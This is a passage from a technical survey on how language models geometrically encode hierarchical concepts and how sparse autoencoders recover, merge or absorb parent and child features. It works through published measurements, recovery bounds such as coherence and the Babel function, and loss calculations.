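Gangloff also found that concept vectors reflect how close two concepts are, but not which one includes the other. Among pairs at the same distance in the graph of definitions, a concept's texts scored higher on an ancestor than on an unrelated structure in only 49–55% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Vectors built from word counts did equally well. A parent-child relation can still be read from the activations, even when the average vectors of the two concepts don't show it. A linear probe had to tell true statements from near misses, such as the false claim that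 the symmetric group S₃ is abelian. It ranked the true statement higher in about 85% of comparisons in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

### Measurements in other layers

The theorem applies only to the final layer. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for the same pattern in the other layers of 25 vision models and 19 language models. They represented each concept by the average vector of its members and took parent-child pairs from WordNet. The mean cosine similarity between child and parent vectors was about 0.72, and the difference between the two (child minus parent) was nearly perpendicular to the parent vector at every layer.

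Together, these two numbers imply that the child's vector is about 1.4 times as long as the parent's, and that the child-specific part is about as long as the parent's vector. A typical child's vector would thus be half parent and half child-specific. However, as Gangloff's comparison shows, a high cosine similarity means little unless we know the cosine similarity between unrelated concepts.

The third regularity Shang and colleagues report is that the differences between a parent's vector and those of two of its children have a cosine similarity of about −0.30, so siblings lie in partly opposite directions from their parent. A simplex would produce this pattern. If k siblings are spread evenly around their parent as the vertices of a regular simplex, the cosine similarity between any two differences is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four siblings. Averaging can also produce it, because if the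 parent's vector is the mean of its children's vectors, the differences add up to zero and cannot all point the same way.

The differences were also consistent between models. After a rotation to align two language models, the difference between two concepts in one model had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 with the same difference in the other. The mean similarity was 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. In untrained networks, it was close to zero. Models therefore learn the differences between concepts from data, and different models learn them in much the same form.

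### Maps from child to parent

Angles describe how parent and child concepts are arranged but do not show that the model uses this arrangement. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether it does with a method they call linear hierarchical encoding, which works in intermediate layers and with names of several tokens. In a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they take the child's vector s at one layer and the parent's vector o at a later layer. They approximate the model's computation of o from s with a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. They then use an approximate inverse of this map to turn each parent's vector into a direction in the space of the child vectors, such as "part of Japan".

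To avoid memorisation, Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For example, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They also kept only facts the model already knew. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction with the largest dot product identified the right parent in 75% of cases. When they randomly reassigned the parents, the success rate was below 2% in the four models tested.

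The causal test consisted of subtracting the true parent's direction from the child's vector and adding another parent's. The model then ranked the new parent above the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 35% for directions from an ordinary linear classifier and 0.14% for random directions of the same length. Directions that identified parents well did not always change the model's answer. In Qwen3 14B, they identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time.

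Another experiment bears on whether a parent and child can be edited separately. Sakata and colleagues changed only the direct parent of a place and then asked about its higher ancestors. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should leave it in Eastern Asia and Asia, while moving it to France should change both the region and the continent. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits that should change only the country changed it in 42% of cases, and the higher ancestors stayed correct in 85%. Edits that should change all three levels changed the country correctly in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. In one successful case, moving Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also moved it to Northern Africa and Africa.

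The 85% is less impressive than it looks, since an edit that does nothing also preserves the higher levels. A cruder method that averages the children's vectors preserved them in 87% of cases but changed the country in only 29%. The changes at higher levels are more informative, because the edit contained no direction for "Africa". They suggest that the model links a child's direct parent to its more distant ancestors, so changing one tends to change the others.

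The most effective maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions and were largely specific to one domain. A single map for all domains still identified the parent in 66% of cases, but its success rate at changing the answer fell from 56% to 36%. The model seems to have no single direction that represents "more general".

### Concepts with several parents

Park et al. and Sakata et al. both assign each child one parent, but hierarchical orthogonality does not require this. If the vectors for "starts with S" and "adjective" are perpendicular, the vector for a word with both properties can be their sum plus a component specific to that word and perpendicular to both. Subtracting either parent then leaves a vector perpendicular to that parent.

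*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* allows a concept to have several parents by describing concepts through attributes. Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and a vector v has the attribute if v·d is at least τ. The vectors with a given attribute form a half-space, and a concept is the region where the half-spaces of its attributes overlap. "Bird" might require feathers, flight and egg-laying, and "eagle" adds hunting, so its region lies inside that of "bird". A concept with two parents lies where the parents' regions intersect. Any two concepts have a most general common child and a most specific common parent, which makes the resulting order a lattice.

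This description also captures which concept includes the other, whereas cosine similarity is the same in both directions. The hypothesis includes a graded score for how far one concept falls under another. The score averages how well the first concept satisfies each attribute, giving more weight to the attributes that matter for the second. For example, suppose a parent has the profile (1, 0) over two attributes and its child has the profile (0.71, 0.71). Their cosine similarity is 0.71 in both directions, but the score is 0.67 for "child falls under parent" and 0.62 for the reverse.

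The central theorem of the lattice paper is that thresholded attributes always produce a lattice. This is true of any table of objects and attributes, so the theorem is not evidence about language models. Whether the model's directions recover the right attributes has to be tested. The paper's tests cover five parts of WordNet, including animals, food and events, and support the hypothesis. But WordNet lists no attributes, so another language model, GPT-4o, supplied both the attributes and the labels. The tests therefore partly measure how well two language models agree.

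### Where the geometry comes from

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what concept vectors should be able to do, whereas *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives it from the statistics of text. Nava and Wyart assume that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other in text more often than their individual frequencies would predict. In the data they examined, this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. For a small hierarchy of organisms, each step reduces it to about 29% of its previous value.

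The assumption leads to predictions about word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on which words occur near it. Earlier work showed that the dot products of these vectors approximate a matrix M, whose entries measure how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The eigenvectors of M are the main axes along which the words differ, and the eigenvalues measure how much they differ along each. If each entry of M depends only on the distance between the two words in the hierarchy, the eigenvectors can be worked out from symmetry.

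In a hierarchy with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, swapping the plant and animal branches doesn't change any distances. An eigenvector can therefore be chosen to treat both branches alike or to give them opposite signs. The same is true of "flower" and "tree", and of "bird" and "fish". Nava and Wyart prove that for such symmetric hierarchies, every eigenvector can be chosen to depend only on the level in the hierarchy or to split the two branches below a single node. They also prove that if co-occurrence decreases with distance, the main split of a larger branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a smaller one.

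With a reduction to 30% per step and entries of 1 on the diagonal, the four largest eigenvalues for the seven words are:

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector distinguishes |
|---|---|
| 1.80 | nothing between branches: all words have the same sign |
| 1.39 | plants from animals |
| 0.91 | flower from tree |
| 0.91 | bird from fish |

The broad distinction comes before the fine ones, so a method that keeps only the strongest axes would learn the parent concepts before it learned to distinguish their children.

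Nava and Wyart tested this on many WordNet hierarchies of 15 words each. They compared the strongest axes of the actual word vectors with those the theory predicts, and measured how much the spaces they span overlap. In word2vec, the overlap was much greater than for randomly reassigned words. The same was true of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, with or without whitening. They then built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied the orthogonality test of Park and colleagues, using separate 70% samples. "Child minus parent" was again nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to "parent", even though these vectors contain no noise and no language model produced them.

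Simple counts of which words occur together are enough to produce the right angle, so it is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to the model but did not arise because it is useful. The tests support the claim about usefulness more firmly than the claim about origin. The theory covers word2vec, which has one vector per word, and leaves out words with several meanings. It is still unknown how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, arrives at the same geometry during training. The interventions by Sakata and colleagues show that language models do use directions for parent concepts, regardless of how those directions arise.

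Co-occurrence may also explain why a network with too few dimensions would keep such overlaps, since overlap between related words helped the toy network of Prieto and colleagues. For a parent and child, the overlap benefits only the reading of the parent. Let "animal" be (3, 0, 0), "dog" (3, 4, 0) and "cat" (3, 0, 4). Projecting the three vectors onto the "animal" direction gives 3 for each, so the overlap does no harm. Projecting onto the "dog" direction gives 5 for "dog" but also 1.8 for "cat", a false signal that comes entirely from the shared parent.

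## How similar two directions can be and still be separated

The overlap between the "dog" and "animal" directions makes it harder to decode an activation vector, that is, to work out which features are active and how strongly, even when both directions are known. A sparse autoencoder must also learn the directions, and it may learn one where the network uses two. Signal processing has exact results on decoding with known directions, but the theory of learning similar directions is newer and covers only special cases.

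### Coherence and unique recovery

Let every direction in a dictionary have length 1. The coherence μ is then the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. Suppose an activation vector is a weighted sum of k directions from the dictionary. If

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then no other combination of k or fewer directions produces the same vector, so the vector alone determines the active features and their strengths.

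*Data-Driven Variational Basis Learning Beyond Neural Networks* (2026) outlines the standard proof. If two different combinations of at most k directions produced the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Let c be its largest coefficient in absolute value. The other directions must cancel this term, but each contributes at most μ|c| along it, so cancelling it takes at least 1/μ other directions. The difference must therefore include at least 1 + 1/μ directions in total. If 2k is smaller than 1 + 1/μ, this is impossible, so two different combinations cannot produce the same vector.

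| Coherence μ | ½(1 + 1/μ) | Largest k the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 0.72 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

The middle value is the average cosine similarity Shang and colleagues measured between child and parent. The lower value illustrates a less similar pair, and the higher value illustrates a nearly parallel one.

At a coherence of 0.72, the guarantee covers only inputs with a single active feature. A text about a dog has at least two, so the guarantee never applies to a parent and child at this angle. Let p be the parent's direction and r the child-specific part, scaled to length 1. A child direction with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the parent is u = 0.72p + 0.69r. A dictionary that contains p, r and u can produce this vector with u alone or with p and r together. The sparsest solution uses only u and leaves out the parent.

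No weaker condition on μ would work for every dictionary. Suppose the directions are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), each divided by √3. Their coherence is 1/3, so the bound is exactly 2 and the guarantee just fails to cover two active features. The first two directions and the last two have the same sum, (2, 0, 0)/√3, so the sum doesn't show which pair is active, even if all four directions are known. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), an early paper on keeping only the k largest activations, gives the condition as k ≤ 1 + 1/μ, without the factor of ½. That version can't be right, because it would allow k = 4 here.

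### Why the bound is often too pessimistic

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a coherence of 0.6, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. Yet every vector in the plane can be written as a combination of the two in exactly one way, and the small autoencoder from the earlier example recovered both strengths without error. The strengths are ambiguous only when some directions can be replaced by combinations of others, which a single close pair does not allow.

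That autoencoder also had a third direction, (−1, 0), opposite to the first. This raises its coherence to 1, so the guarantee covers nothing. But latents can't have negative activations, so the third direction can't substitute for the first. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. A coherence near 1 may therefore come from opposite directions rather than from similar parent and child directions.

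Having many more directions than dimensions can also rule out the guarantee, however well training spreads the directions out. Shi and colleagues review the Welch bound, under which M directions in n dimensions have a coherence of at least √((M − n)/(n(M − 1))). The autoencoders of Nelson and colleagues have 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, so their coherence is at least 0.033 and the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents per input. These autoencoders use 40, so the guarantee cannot apply to them.

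The Babel function, which Tropp introduced in 2004, is less sensitive to a single close pair than coherence is. For a number r, it is the largest sum of absolute cosine similarities between one direction and any r others. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it because coherence can be misleadingly high when most similarities are small and one is large. With the Babel function, the condition for recovery is that its values at k and k − 1 add up to less than 1.

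Suppose one pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.31 and all other pairs have 0.02. Coherence guarantees the recovery of up to two active features, while the Babel function guarantees up to ten. If the close pair has a cosine similarity of 0.72 instead, both guarantee only one. The Babel condition fails for two active features once any pair exceeds 0.5, so it doesn't help with a typical parent and child. Neither measure accounts for which features occur together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that autoencoders based on matching pursuit, which choose latents one at a time, can tolerate closely aligned directions as long as the two are not active on the same input. A parent and child don't meet this condition, because the child never occurs without its parent.

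The restricted isometry property concerns whole groups of directions. Let z be a list of strengths with at most k entries above or below zero, and Dz the activation vector they produce. The property holds with tolerance ε if, for every such z,

(1 − ε)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖z‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the squared length. With perpendicular directions, ε would be zero. If the property holds for groups of 2k directions with ε below 1, two different lists of k strengths can't produce the same vector, because their difference would have length zero. Shi and colleagues note that suitable random dictionaries meet such conditions for much larger k than coherence can certify.

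If two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, combining them with strengths 1 and −1 gives a vector with squared length 2(1 − ρ), instead of the 2 that perpendicular directions would give. The tolerance is therefore at least ρ, which is 0.72 for a typical parent and child and 0.98 for a very close pair. Neither value rules out unique recovery, but at 0.98 two quite different lists of strengths produce almost the same vector.

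### Checking the condition on real autoencoders

No one can check every group of 40 latents out of 4,096, so Nelson and colleagues require the restricted isometry property only for latents that are active on at least one of two actual inputs. They prove that two autoencoders have nearly the same directions and activations if both meet this condition, reconstruct well and receive varied enough data.

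One of the theorem's assumptions excludes a strict parent-child pair. For every latent, some pairs of inputs must share that latent and no other. Any two texts about dogs also share "animal", so a dog latent can't meet this requirement if the dog and animal latents are each active exactly when their feature is present. It can if the animal latent stays inactive on texts about dogs. The theorem can therefore apply to a dictionary that mixes parent and child features, but not to one that separates them.

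Nelson and colleagues measure overlap by summing each latent's squared cosine similarities with the others in its group, then averaging these sums over the group. In a standard TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average was 0.183. Random directions would give about 0.10 for groups of this size, so the typical overlap is only moderately higher than chance. But the average can be low even when a few parents and children overlap badly, because a single pair with a cosine similarity of 0.72 adds just 0.013 to the average of a group of 80.

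### Whether the encoder finds the right features

Even if only one set of features fits, finding it may take a search that a simple encoder can't perform. Makhzani and Frey studied the simplest case, in which the encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each decoder direction and keeps the k largest. They prove that it selects the right features if kμ is at most half the ratio of the weakest active feature's strength to the strongest's. Counting the overlaps a little more carefully gives

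k < ½(1 + s/μ),

where s is that ratio. For equal strengths this is the classical bound. If the weakest feature is half as strong as the strongest, the bound at μ = 0.31 falls from 2.1 to 1.3, so the guarantee no longer covers two features.

Makhzani and Frey argue that because the encoder works once training has converged, the learned dictionary must be sufficiently incoherent. This reverses the theorem, in which low coherence implies that the encoder works. An encoder can also work on a highly coherent dictionary if the close directions are rarely active together.

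To measure how much the encoder matters, Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders, which allowed negative activations, on artificial data generated from 4,096 random directions. Different training runs produced nearly the same dictionaries, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.935 between matched directions. Yet for the same input, the sets of active latents overlapped by only 49%, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number active in either run. When a step-by-step search algorithm chose the active latents from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 91%, which suggests that the directions were good enough and the simple encoder caused most of the mismatch.

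Better-conditioned dictionaries did not solve this on Pythia-160M. Adding a penalty on overlap to the same type of autoencoder raised agreement from 40% to 47% for the search algorithm but lowered it from 63% to 53% for the encoder.

### Noise in the estimated strengths

An activation vector also contains much that a given parent and child don't explain, such as many weak features. Treat this as noise with variance σ² in every direction. To read the child's strength without interference, the reading vector must be at right angles to the parent's direction and have a dot product of 1 with the child's. The shortest such vector has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). In the earlier example with ρ = 0.6, the encoder direction (1, −0.75) had a length of 1.25, which is 1/0.8. The noise in the reading grows with the length of the reading vector, so its variance is

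σ²/(1 − ρ²).

Compared with perpendicular directions, the variance of each estimated strength is about 1.1 times as large at a cosine similarity of 0.31, 2.1 times at 0.72, and 25 times at 0.98. An estimate that is too high for "animal" also tends to come with one that is too low for "dog". At 0.98, the sum of the two strengths has a variance of about σ², but their difference has a variance of 100σ², so the total can be estimated accurately while its division between parent and child remains almost unknown.

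Reading each feature with its own direction keeps the noise variance at σ², but the reading also includes ρ times the other feature's strength, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions. Removing this interference lowers the expected squared error only if σ² is below (1 − ρ²) times the other feature's squared strength. If that strength is 1, the noise's standard deviation must be below 0.69 at a cosine similarity of 0.72, and below 0.20 at 0.98.

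The measured angle between two features depends on the coordinates, but changing coordinates can't make the features easier to separate. Gangloff found parent and child vectors nearly perpendicular after whitening, and at a cosine similarity of 0.1 the variance is only 1% higher than for perpendicular vectors. However, whitening also rescales the noise, which may then be stronger in the directions that distinguish the two features.

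### Storing only the child-specific part

A dictionary doesn't have to contain the child's whole vector. In the earlier example with "animal" as (3, 0) and "dog" as (3, 4), it can contain the child-specific part, (0, 4), instead. Any activation vector is still a sum of the two, because

z_p(3, 0) + z_c(3, 4) = (z_p + z_c)(3, 0) + z_c(0, 4).

The parent's activation now measures all the "animal" content in the text, including the part that the whole "dog" vector used to represent. If we add "cat" as (3, 0, 4), the three whole vectors have a coherence of 0.6, which limits the guarantee to one active feature. Replacing the "dog" and "cat" vectors with their child-specific parts reduces the coherence to zero and removes this limit. Each feature's own direction can then also serve as its reading vector.

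Storing only the child-specific part removes the extra noise from the parent's estimate, so its variance falls from σ²/5.8 to σ²/9. The child's variance stays at σ²/16, because only the second coordinate distinguishes a dog from other animals. This removes the confusion between parent and child, but it can't strengthen a weak signal. If the whole child vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the parent, the child-specific part has a length of only 0.20, whichever dictionary is used.

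A text about a dog now needs two latents instead of one. The extra latent matters when the dictionary is learned by training for sparsity, but not when someone chooses the dictionary by hand.

### Learning directions that are close together

High coherence between directions can disrupt training even when the features have no parent-child structure. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions and 16 active features per input. Each direction combines its own component with one shared by all directions. Without the shared component, every method worked well. At an expected coherence of 0.9, standard autoencoders became unstable, and more than 95% of their latents could end up permanently inactive. In a variant with an additional penalty, about 41% still did. Because all 1,024 directions share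 one component, the test resembles a very large family of sibling features and is harder than separating a single close pair.

Existing recovery theorems tend not to cover a parent and child. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that an autoencoder with enough latents can recover all features if the features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. Extremely sparse here means that almost every input with any active feature has exactly one. A parent and child break this condition because the child is active only when its parent is, and they usually break the other because their directions point partly the same way.

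Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, calculate when an autoencoder merges two directions into one. They study models that represent images and text in the same space, where a concept can have one direction for images and another for text. For 65 kinds of object, the average cosine similarity between the image and text directions was about 0.49. If the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are directions, some directions have to share a latent, even without a sparsity penalty. When all features are equally strong, directions that are close in angle tend to share first. Merging two directions with cosine similarity ρ gives a squared error of 1 − ρ, which is 0.02 for a pair at 0.98, while dropping a feature gives an error of 1.

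With enough latents, two directions merge only if a penalty favours merging. Lee, Kwon and colleagues analyse a penalty that encourages an image and its caption to activate the same latent. For each latent, they square its activations on the image and the caption, add the squares and take the square root. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of these values over all latents.

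Suppose the concept has strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct both inputs exactly and each adds λ, for a total cost of 2λ. A merged latent points halfway between the two directions. Its dot product with each is √((1 + ρ)/2), which leaves a squared error of (1 − ρ)/2 per input, or 1 − ρ for both. The penalty is λ√(1 + ρ). Merging is therefore cheaper when

1 − ρ < λ(2 − √(1 + ρ)).

A weaker penalty λ is enough to merge two directions when they are closer together. The smallest λ at which merging gives the lowest loss is 0.81 for a cosine similarity ρ of 0.31, 0.41 for ρ = 0.72 and 0.03 for ρ = 0.98. If the concept's strength varies, these thresholds are multiplied by the ratio of its mean square to its mean. At a much larger λ, above 1.31 for ρ = 0.72, leaving both features out gives the lowest loss.

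This result does not transfer directly to ordinary sparse autoencoders. With an L1 penalty, merging the two features gives a lower loss than storing them separately only when λ exceeds 1 + √((1 + ρ)/2), or 1.93 at ρ = 0.72. But once λ exceeds 1, leaving both features out already gives a lower loss than storing them separately, so merging is never the best option. This is because each input contains only one of the two directions and needs one latent whether or not they are merged. Merging saves a latent only when several of the features occur in the same input.

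### HiPACE and the merging of siblings

Zhang analyses that situation in HiPACE, for families such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". The parent has a direction v of length 1. Each of its K children has a child-specific direction rᵢ of length 1, at right angles to v and to the other children's. The whole vector of a child is

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ,

where α sets how much the children differ. Its cosine similarity with v is 1/√(1 + α²), so an α of 0.96 corresponds to 0.72. Each child is active independently with the same probability. If k children are active, the activation vector is the sum of their vectors, which is kv plus α times the sum of their child-specific directions.

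Zhang compares two dictionaries, with a cost equal to the squared error plus λ for every active latent. A dictionary of whole child vectors reconstructs the input exactly with k latents and costs λk. A dictionary with only the parent's direction uses one latent with activation k. It leaves out all the child-specific parts, whose total squared length is α²k, and so costs α²k + λ. The parent alone is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which means

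λ ≥ λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

For example, with α = 0.5 and three active children, λ_c is 0.375. At λ = 0.4, the loss is 1.2 with the child vectors and 1.15 with the parent alone, so merging the family gives a slightly lower loss.

When only one child is active, the denominator is zero and the boundary is infinite. Both dictionaries then use one latent, but only the child vector reconstructs the input exactly, so no penalty, however large, makes merging worthwhile. This is the usual case in an is-a hierarchy, because an animal is a dog or a cat but not both. The boundary matters only when one activation vector represents several siblings, as it might in a sentence about apples and pears.

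Zhang tested the formula on artificial data for 30 combinations of K and α², with 20,000 inputs each. For each combination, Zhang found the λ at which the parent alone gave the lower loss on half of the inputs with at least two active children. The largest difference from the predicted λ was 5.3%. However, the test computes the same two losses as the derivation, so it confirms the algebra and the averaging over inputs, not the behaviour of trained autoencoders. It also excludes inputs with one active child, where the parent alone never gives the lower loss. If each child is active 30% of the time, 26% of the inputs for a family of eight have fewer than two active children.

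Trained TopK autoencoders are a better test. In 12 of 16 combinations, their switch from child vectors to the parent direction occurred close to the predicted point. The four exceptions all had 16 children, and their dictionaries kept a parent direction alongside child-specific ones.

### Evidence from a language model

The tests on Pythia-160m used public TopK autoencoders and families of nouns from WordNet. Zhang estimated λ_c for each family, using the family's size in place of the unknown number of active children. The dictionary gap is how closely the decoder directions match the family's shared direction, minus the average match for its children. The theory predicts a smaller gap where λ_c is higher, because merging should be rarer there.

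On 50 families, the rank correlation after controlling for family size was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. With the method fixed, the same correlation was −0.605 on 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 on 41 families at layer 11, none of which had been used to choose the method. None of 500 sets of randomly assembled siblings produced correlations as strong. The relationship was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

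Zhang had preregistered a different measure, the share of a family's words for which the same latent was the most active. This share should have had a correlation of −0.6 or lower with λ_c, but the correlation was +0.41. Family size explains much of this, since the same latent is more often the most active by chance in a small family. After a correction for chance, the correlation was close to zero, which still does not support the theory. Zhang then developed the gap measure on the first 50 families, with a different definition of the shared direction at each layer.

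The new families are evidence that the gap measure generalises, but they do not support the prediction about which latents are active. They also test only part of the formula, because once family size is held constant, λ_c varies only with how much the children differ from their shared direction. The correlations therefore show that dictionaries favour the parent less in families with more distinct children. This agrees with the theory, but it would also follow from a simpler explanation, that distinct children are easier to find. Word frequency might also contribute, since the controls do not match families on it.

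The interventions did not separate parent and child any better. In the experiments described earlier, adding the parent direction and adding a child direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount, 0.0523 logits. In the theoretical model, a child vector scaled to length 1 contains only part of the parent's direction, so if the two were cleanly separated, adding the child direction should have had a smaller effect.

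Zhang uses "absorption" for the parent-only solution, in which the child-specific parts disappear and the shared direction remains. Most of the literature would call this merging. The dictionary of whole child vectors is much closer to absorption in the earlier sense, since each vector includes a full copy of the parent's direction v. Neither solution separates parent and child, and λ_c is the boundary between them.

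A dictionary with v and all the child-specific directions would separate the parent and child features, but it needs k + 1 latents for an exact reconstruction, while a dictionary of whole child vectors needs k. For a text about a single dog, the penalty is 2λ with the first dictionary and λ with the second, so the second has the lower penalty however small λ is.

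## Absorption of a parent feature into its child

When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activation vectors, several specific latents often replace one general latent. Bricken and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called it feature splitting. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. Their autoencoder with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The one with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

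One of the three latents was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule, but when the researchers decoded the strings on which it was most active, they found ordinary text. Together, the three seemed to cover everything that the single latent had covered.

This kind of splitting does little harm, because anyone who finds all the pieces can recombine them into the general concept. Chanin and colleagues use this fact to detect splitting. They train a linear probe on only the k most useful latents and measure how much its F1 score rises as k increases. F1 combines precision (the share of tokens the probe picks out that have the feature) with recall (the share of tokens with the feature that the probe picks out). They count any gain above 0.03 as a split. One autoencoder had split "starts with L" into a capital and a lowercase latent, and going from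 one latent to two raised the score by about 0.08. Each further latent added less than 0.01.

In absorption, a latent seems to track a general (parent) feature but doesn't activate on some inputs that have it, with no visible pattern to the exceptions. On those inputs, a more specific latent activates and supplies the parent's direction as well as its own. For instance, a latent for the word "short" may also supply the direction for "starts with S", though someone looking for the latents that represent "starts with S" wouldn't think to include it.

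The difference affects how to interpret the specific latents. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal a set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that smaller dictionaries summarise each cluster. A rival view is that many specific latents are composites of more basic features, and that these composites exist only because training rewards sparsity. Absorption fits the rival view because it makes the child latent's decoder direction a sum of the parent and child features.

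### Why the loss rewards absorption

The data alone do not determine how much of the parent's direction belongs to the child, as the identity with δ showed. Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty settles the matter in favour of absorption. They consider two latents with these vectors:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | a_p − δa_c | a_p |
| Child | a_c | a_c + δa_p |

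Here a_p and a_c are again the directions of parent and child, and δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). These latents reconstruct the input exactly for every δ, so the reconstruction loss has no influence on the choice. The L1 penalty, however, is proportional to the sum of the activations, which is 1 when only the parent is present and 2 − δ when both are. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is. The average sum is then

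p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, the sparsity term falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Because the reconstruction loss does not penalize absorption, even a tiny sparsity penalty makes δ = 1 optimal.

The proof assumes that the features are at right angles, that they always have strength 1, and that the child never occurs without the parent. It compares only autoencoders within this family. It therefore shows that absorption beats the correct solution, but it doesn't rule out a better third solution or show that training always ends at δ = 1.

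The proof also lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1. Most autoencoders forbid this, because they could otherwise reduce the penalty simply by lengthening every decoder vector and shrinking every activation. If the child's decoder vector has length 1, its latent needs an activation of √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, which uses up part of the saving:

| δ | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with decoder vectors of length 1 | Average number of active latents |
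|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

The conclusion still holds, although the saving shrinks from 0.050 to 0.029. The last column is the relevant one for TopK autoencoders because they limit the number of active latents, not the sum of their activations. Partial absorption doesn't reduce the number of active latents, but full absorption frees one on every input that contains the child.

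A solution's lower loss does not guarantee that training finds it. In an example from *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the three remaining dog breeds. According to the paper's theorem, hierarchies produce such patterns at partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss. Even careful training can get stuck at these points, but the theorem does not cover how often this happens.

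### Toy experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on artificial 50-dimensional vectors built from four features. The features were at right angles to one another and had strength 1. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these vectors, with an L1 coefficient of only 0.00003. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature exactly.

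They then made the second feature occur only together with the first, though still in 5% of inputs, which gives the probabilities used in the example above. The autoencoder learned full absorption. The parent latent never activated when the child feature was present, and the child latent's decoder direction was the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features were still correct. Since the feature directions and frequencies had stayed the same, the hierarchy must have caused the change.

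Real features seldom imply each other perfectly, so the researchers also let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time. Absorption still occurred, but it was weaker. When both features were present, the parent latent's activation was 0.67 and the child latent's was 1.05. When the child occurred alone, the child latent's activation was 0.95. All three numbers correspond to a δ of about 0.33, which gives a squared error of about 0.10 whenever the child occurs alone. The smaller penalty on the far more common inputs with both features outweighs that error.

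A rough calculation shows how the two effects balance. Let p₀₁ be the probability that the child occurs alone. For small δ, absorption adds about p₀₁δ² to the reconstruction loss and saves about λp₁₁δ in the penalty, so the total is lowest at

δ ≈ λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁).

If the child occurs with its parent 95% of the time, p₁₁/p₀₁ is 19, and a λ of 0.03 gives a δ of about 0.29. In the independent case, the ratio is 1/3, and the same λ gives a δ of 0.005, which is too small to notice. The formula also predicts that a stronger penalty can produce full absorption even when the child sometimes occurs alone. This happened in a similar run, where quadrupling the L1 coefficient lowered the parent latent's activation from 0.61 to zero.

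Variation in strength has a similar effect. When the parent's strength varied around 1 in the earlier experiment, the parent latent could still be weakly active alongside the child, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. The child latent contains the parent and child features in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent has to supply whatever is missing when the true proportion differs.

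*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a continuous form of absorption in autoencoders trained on images. The paper distinguishes hard absorption, in which the parent latent does not activate, from soft absorption, in which it activates more weakly as the child latent grows stronger. The identity predicts the soft form, because the parent latent's activation is the parent's strength minus δ times the child's.

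Absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no such penalty, on 12 features at right angles to each other. The parent was present in 40% of inputs and the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features was present in 15% of inputs. With k = 2, the autoencoder again showed clear absorption.

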